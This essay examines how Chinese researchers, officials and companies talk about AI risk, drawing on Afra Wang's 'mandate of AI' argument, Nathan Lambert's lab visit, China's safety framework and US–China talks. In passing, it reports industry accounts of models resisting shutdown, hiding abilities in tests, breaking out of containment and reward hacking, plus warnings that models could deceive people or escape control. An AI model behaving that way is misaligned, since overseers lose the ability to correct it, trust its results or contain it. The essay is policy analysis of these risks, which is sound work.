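Wang has also studied the Industrial Party, an intellectual movement of Chinese technologists with enormous ambitions. It has no formal organisation, and its members see engineering and industry as the true source of national power. Its best-known novel is *The Morning Star of Lingao*, which members of an internet forum began writing together around 2006. Wang's *First, Dig the Latrines* explains the plot, in which 500 modern Chinese people travel back to the Ming dynasty, land on the island of Hainan and start an industrial revolution. One contributor, a structural engineer called Ma Qianzu, had the settlers begin with latrines because disease would threaten them before politics did.

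Wang thinks the novel reveres industrial capacity "to the point of blindness". She told Kuo that its readers are few but influential, mostly male engineers and programmers who see themselves as pillars of China's industrialisation.

The Industrial Party's worldview supports a technology race even without a belief in AGI. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's glossary entry *Industrial Party*, the movement's writers consider technology the most critical element in China's rivalry with the United States. They blame technological weakness for China's humiliation by foreign powers and fear that it could happen again. Someone who believes this has reason to want Chinese chips, robots and AI models as soon as possible, even if they think superintelligence is nonsense. The faith gap could therefore be as wide as Wang says, and China could still compete hard for technological power.

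The movement's current influence is less clear. Kuo and Wang discussed its logic in connection with "new quality productive forces", the Communist Party's slogan for advanced industry. But Wang also called China a "post-Industrial Party society", in which tired young people would rather "lie flat" than strive. Ma rejects the Industrial Party label and complains that engineers are at most consulted on policy.

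When Wang asked Ma whether China was pursuing AGI, he answered, "Everyone is pursuing AGI." He added that he didn't know if anyone could achieve it and that the question hardly mattered, because existing AI could already displace 99% of people. He expects a rupture within perhaps two to five years and has made exercise his first priority so he can live to see more of it.

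## Who in China speaks about AI risk

Nathan Lambert visited Chinese labs with Afra Wang in April 2026 and asked researchers about AI's economic effects and long-term social risks. He writes in Interconnects that far fewer researchers there than in America had opinions on these subjects or wanted to influence them. His questions seemed to confuse the researchers, as if the subjects were outside their job. One replied by citing Dan Wang's idea that engineers run China and lawyers run America.

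Lambert first attributed this to the researchers' "extreme humility". On 7 May he removed that phrase and wrote that they had grown up in a system that doesn't encourage opinions on how society should change. In *Mandate of AI*, Wang calls his observation "very accurate", but she thinks the explanation is political rather than a matter of temperament.

### An unwritten contract

Wang argues that every society settles who may define the future long before it settles who will build it. In Silicon Valley, the industry's very rich leaders have taken on what she calls the mandate of AI, the role of deciding what AI is for and thinking through its consequences for humanity. They tell the public that AI may bring paradise or catastrophe, and they assume that Silicon Valley will create the future in either case.

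According to Wang, China has an "inexplicit social contract" under which companies only build the technology, while questions about jobs, inequality and human meaning belong to the state and to the academic institutions it funds and endorses.

The contract explains why researchers kept telling the visitors, "I want AI to replace myself." Someone who says this admits that AI will take jobs but volunteers only their own. They leave forecasts about other people's jobs to planners and claim no say over where AI is heading. Robotics founders similarly said they wanted robots to solve the labour shortage. Taken literally, though, the researchers' statement is very ambitious, because an AI that could replace them could do AI research, which is how recursive self-improvement begins.

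Wang infers the contract from conversations like these and cites no rule or instruction. She does show that the state will overrule companies on other matters. Just before the trip, regulators blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up that had tried to distance itself from its Chinese origins by moving to Singapore. Lambert saw no sign that top officials influenced technical decisions about models, which fits Wang's view that the companies handle the engineering.

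Her explanation is close to Lambert's revised one, but he thinks the researchers' upbringing has left them with few opinions about society, while her explanation allows that they may have many and consider it unwise to share them. Lambert also found that the researchers often shrugged off questions about the business side of AI, which is hardly a forbidden subject, and this favours his version. Many of the people building the models were also still students.

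The commenter under Lambert's post who claimed to work at a Chinese lab fits Wang's version better. This person wrote that building superintelligence requires people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence" and able to think about society, politics and morality, but that in practice an engineering mindset and "power" often overwhelm such thinking. Lambert received this developed view of AI's social risks after the formal meetings were over. One comment proves little about a whole industry, but it is a good reason not to assume that the labs are indifferent to these risks because they are silent about them.

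### Warnings from officials and scholars

If the state has reserved the big questions for itself and its academics, we would expect officials and academics to be the ones discussing them. Wang doesn't list loss of human control over AI among those questions, but Chinese officials have said a good deal about it.

In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. In July 2026, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, according to Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. He called for early-warning and emergency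 response systems to keep AI "always under human control".

A more detailed official text is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026. TC260, a national standards committee, drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. TC260 warns in the preface that AI has begun to accelerate its own development through recursive self-improvement and may come to exceed human control. According to MIRI, the framework also covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities in tests or broke out of containment.

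Companies helped to write the framework under a state committee. Its drafters say they are seeking the "correct answers" to AI's four "questions of the times", which is a clear claim to a mandate over AI. The companies' involvement suggests that a Chinese company can discuss loss of control when the government convenes the discussion.

The framework probably has little direct force. The Carnegie Endowment described the previous version as non-binding but thought it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. One sentence in the new version gives development and safety equal weight, makes innovation the first priority, and makes preventing risk both the starting point and the goal. Officials could cite it to support either caution or speed.

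Some scholars are blunter. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He also signed an open letter that year calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Zeng helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, along with the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. Leading Chinese institutions launched it during the French AI summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. A few months later, Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

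Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo for its April 2025 session on AI, where Xi spoke of winning superiority. Three months later, Zheng warned publicly that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It is not known whether he told the Politburo this. But at least one person with access to China's top leaders takes seriously an idea that Wang associates with Silicon Valley.

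The prominence of these scholars supports Wang's argument, since they mostly work in the kind of institution she has in mind. But they have also acted on their own initiative. Zeng joined an international campaign, and the Carnegie Endowment describes the safety association as an institute that some of China's top AI thinkers built themselves.

The content of the warnings is harder to fit into Wang's account. She writes that the state sees AI as an instrument of national upgrading, but officials who worry that AI could improve itself or refuse to shut down have a more complicated view, since nobody expects an instrument to do either.

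According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of AGI but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That ranking came before the 2026 framework and may have changed since. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. On that view, loss of control is one more hazard for the state to manage, and Wang's picture of AI as an instrument still holds, in a weaker form.

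### What the companies do

Chinese AI companies act on some narrower risks. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had curbed its Kimi model's capacity for cyberattacks. Concordia's briefings that autumn also covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which an AI agent games the measure of success instead of doing its task.

Moonshot's decision is slightly at odds with Wang's account, because the company limited its own product to reduce a danger to the public. But the risk was already on the state's agenda. The think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low had also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Curbing a model's hacking ability is also an engineering task, which Moonshot's researchers could do without taking a public position on inequality or the meaning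 of human life.

ByteDance's new safety department is almost no evidence of whether the company worries about catastrophe. ByteDance reportedly created a top-level unit for "AI data and safety", alongside Douyin, its Chinese video app, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). The unit's head used to oversee platform responsibility at TikTok. But the unit grew out of a data team, and the work described is mostly sourcing, generating, cleaning and evaluating data for ByteDance's models. The department also fits easily within Wang's social contract.

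A better counterexample is the 2025 speech on superintelligence by Alibaba's chief executive, which Wang wrote about. If the state alone defines the future, a chief executive should be wary of giving such a speech. Perhaps the contract lets companies predict what AI will be able to do, as long as they leave discussion of its effects on society to others. Wang doesn't draw that distinction, but it would reconcile the speech with what she heard in the labs.

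### A quiet public

Wang writes of China's "orchestrated optimism" about AI and robotics. Her example is the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's New Year show, where Unitree's humanoid robots performed kung fu, parkour and a nunchuck routine. But she also writes that society and the state are "aligned in their optimism about AI", which she counts among China's strengths. The first phrase suggests that the state stages the optimism, and the second that people share it.

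Surveys support the second phrase. Stanford's *AI Index Report* (2025) cites an Ipsos poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, but this probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

Even sincere optimism doesn't show that people have agreed to leave the debate to the state. Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) describes "extensive political and ideological controls" on generative AI in the country. A poll that finds most people hopeful can't record the objections they might have picked up from a freer press or an organised campaign. Wang writes that people in China don't see AI as an elite technology to contain or as a threat to equality, yet she found plenty of dread in the AI class outside Hangzhou. People can evidently fear what AI will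 do to their own lives without making political demands about it, and political control is probably part of the reason.

The same doubt applies to the labs. If other labs need a propaganda department's approval to speak publicly, as H says DeepSeek does, "social contract" is too gentle a term, because it implies that both parties agreed.

### Talking to Washington

Official talks offer some evidence of what Chinese safety language means in practice. The first US–China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. That November, however, Xi and Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

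The two governments then held no further AI dialogue for two years. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* recounts that Trump and Xi agreed to start one when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they scheduled a round for November and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models was involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

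When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

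China was more willing than the United States to endorse international rules, but that doesn't show that it is holding back its own AI. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicted before one of the summits that Beijing would not negotiate on safety in good faith. He recommended a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. What happened in Geneva partly supports his prediction. But his approach would confirm a suspicion in China, where state media have accused America of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, according to Kimmel in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

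China's offers can be self-interested and still sincere. A country that is behind has good reason to want a rule that slows everyone down, and it might well keep that rule for as long as it stayed behind. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition, which doesn't require either country to trust the other's motives. Xiao is a scholar at Tsinghua University, which fits Wang's account of who may speak.

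MIRI's collection better shows the limits of official caution. The institute looked for the most promising Chinese statements, and none of those it found commits China to delaying a model or slowing a lab. Xi's promise about nuclear weapons is specific, but it restricts the use of AI, not its development. Chinese also uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so an official who calls for AI safety may be thinking of hackers or political stability.

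Zeng, Yao and Xue have spoken publicly about AI risk for years, so it is fairly easy to correct any Americans who take the labs' silence for indifference and conclude that China has nobody to talk to about it. There is much less evidence so far on whether Beijing would slow down if Washington did, though Americans who take official speeches as a sign of restraint may expect it to. It would be some evidence if a Chinese regulator held back a leading model because the model had failed a test for loss of control.
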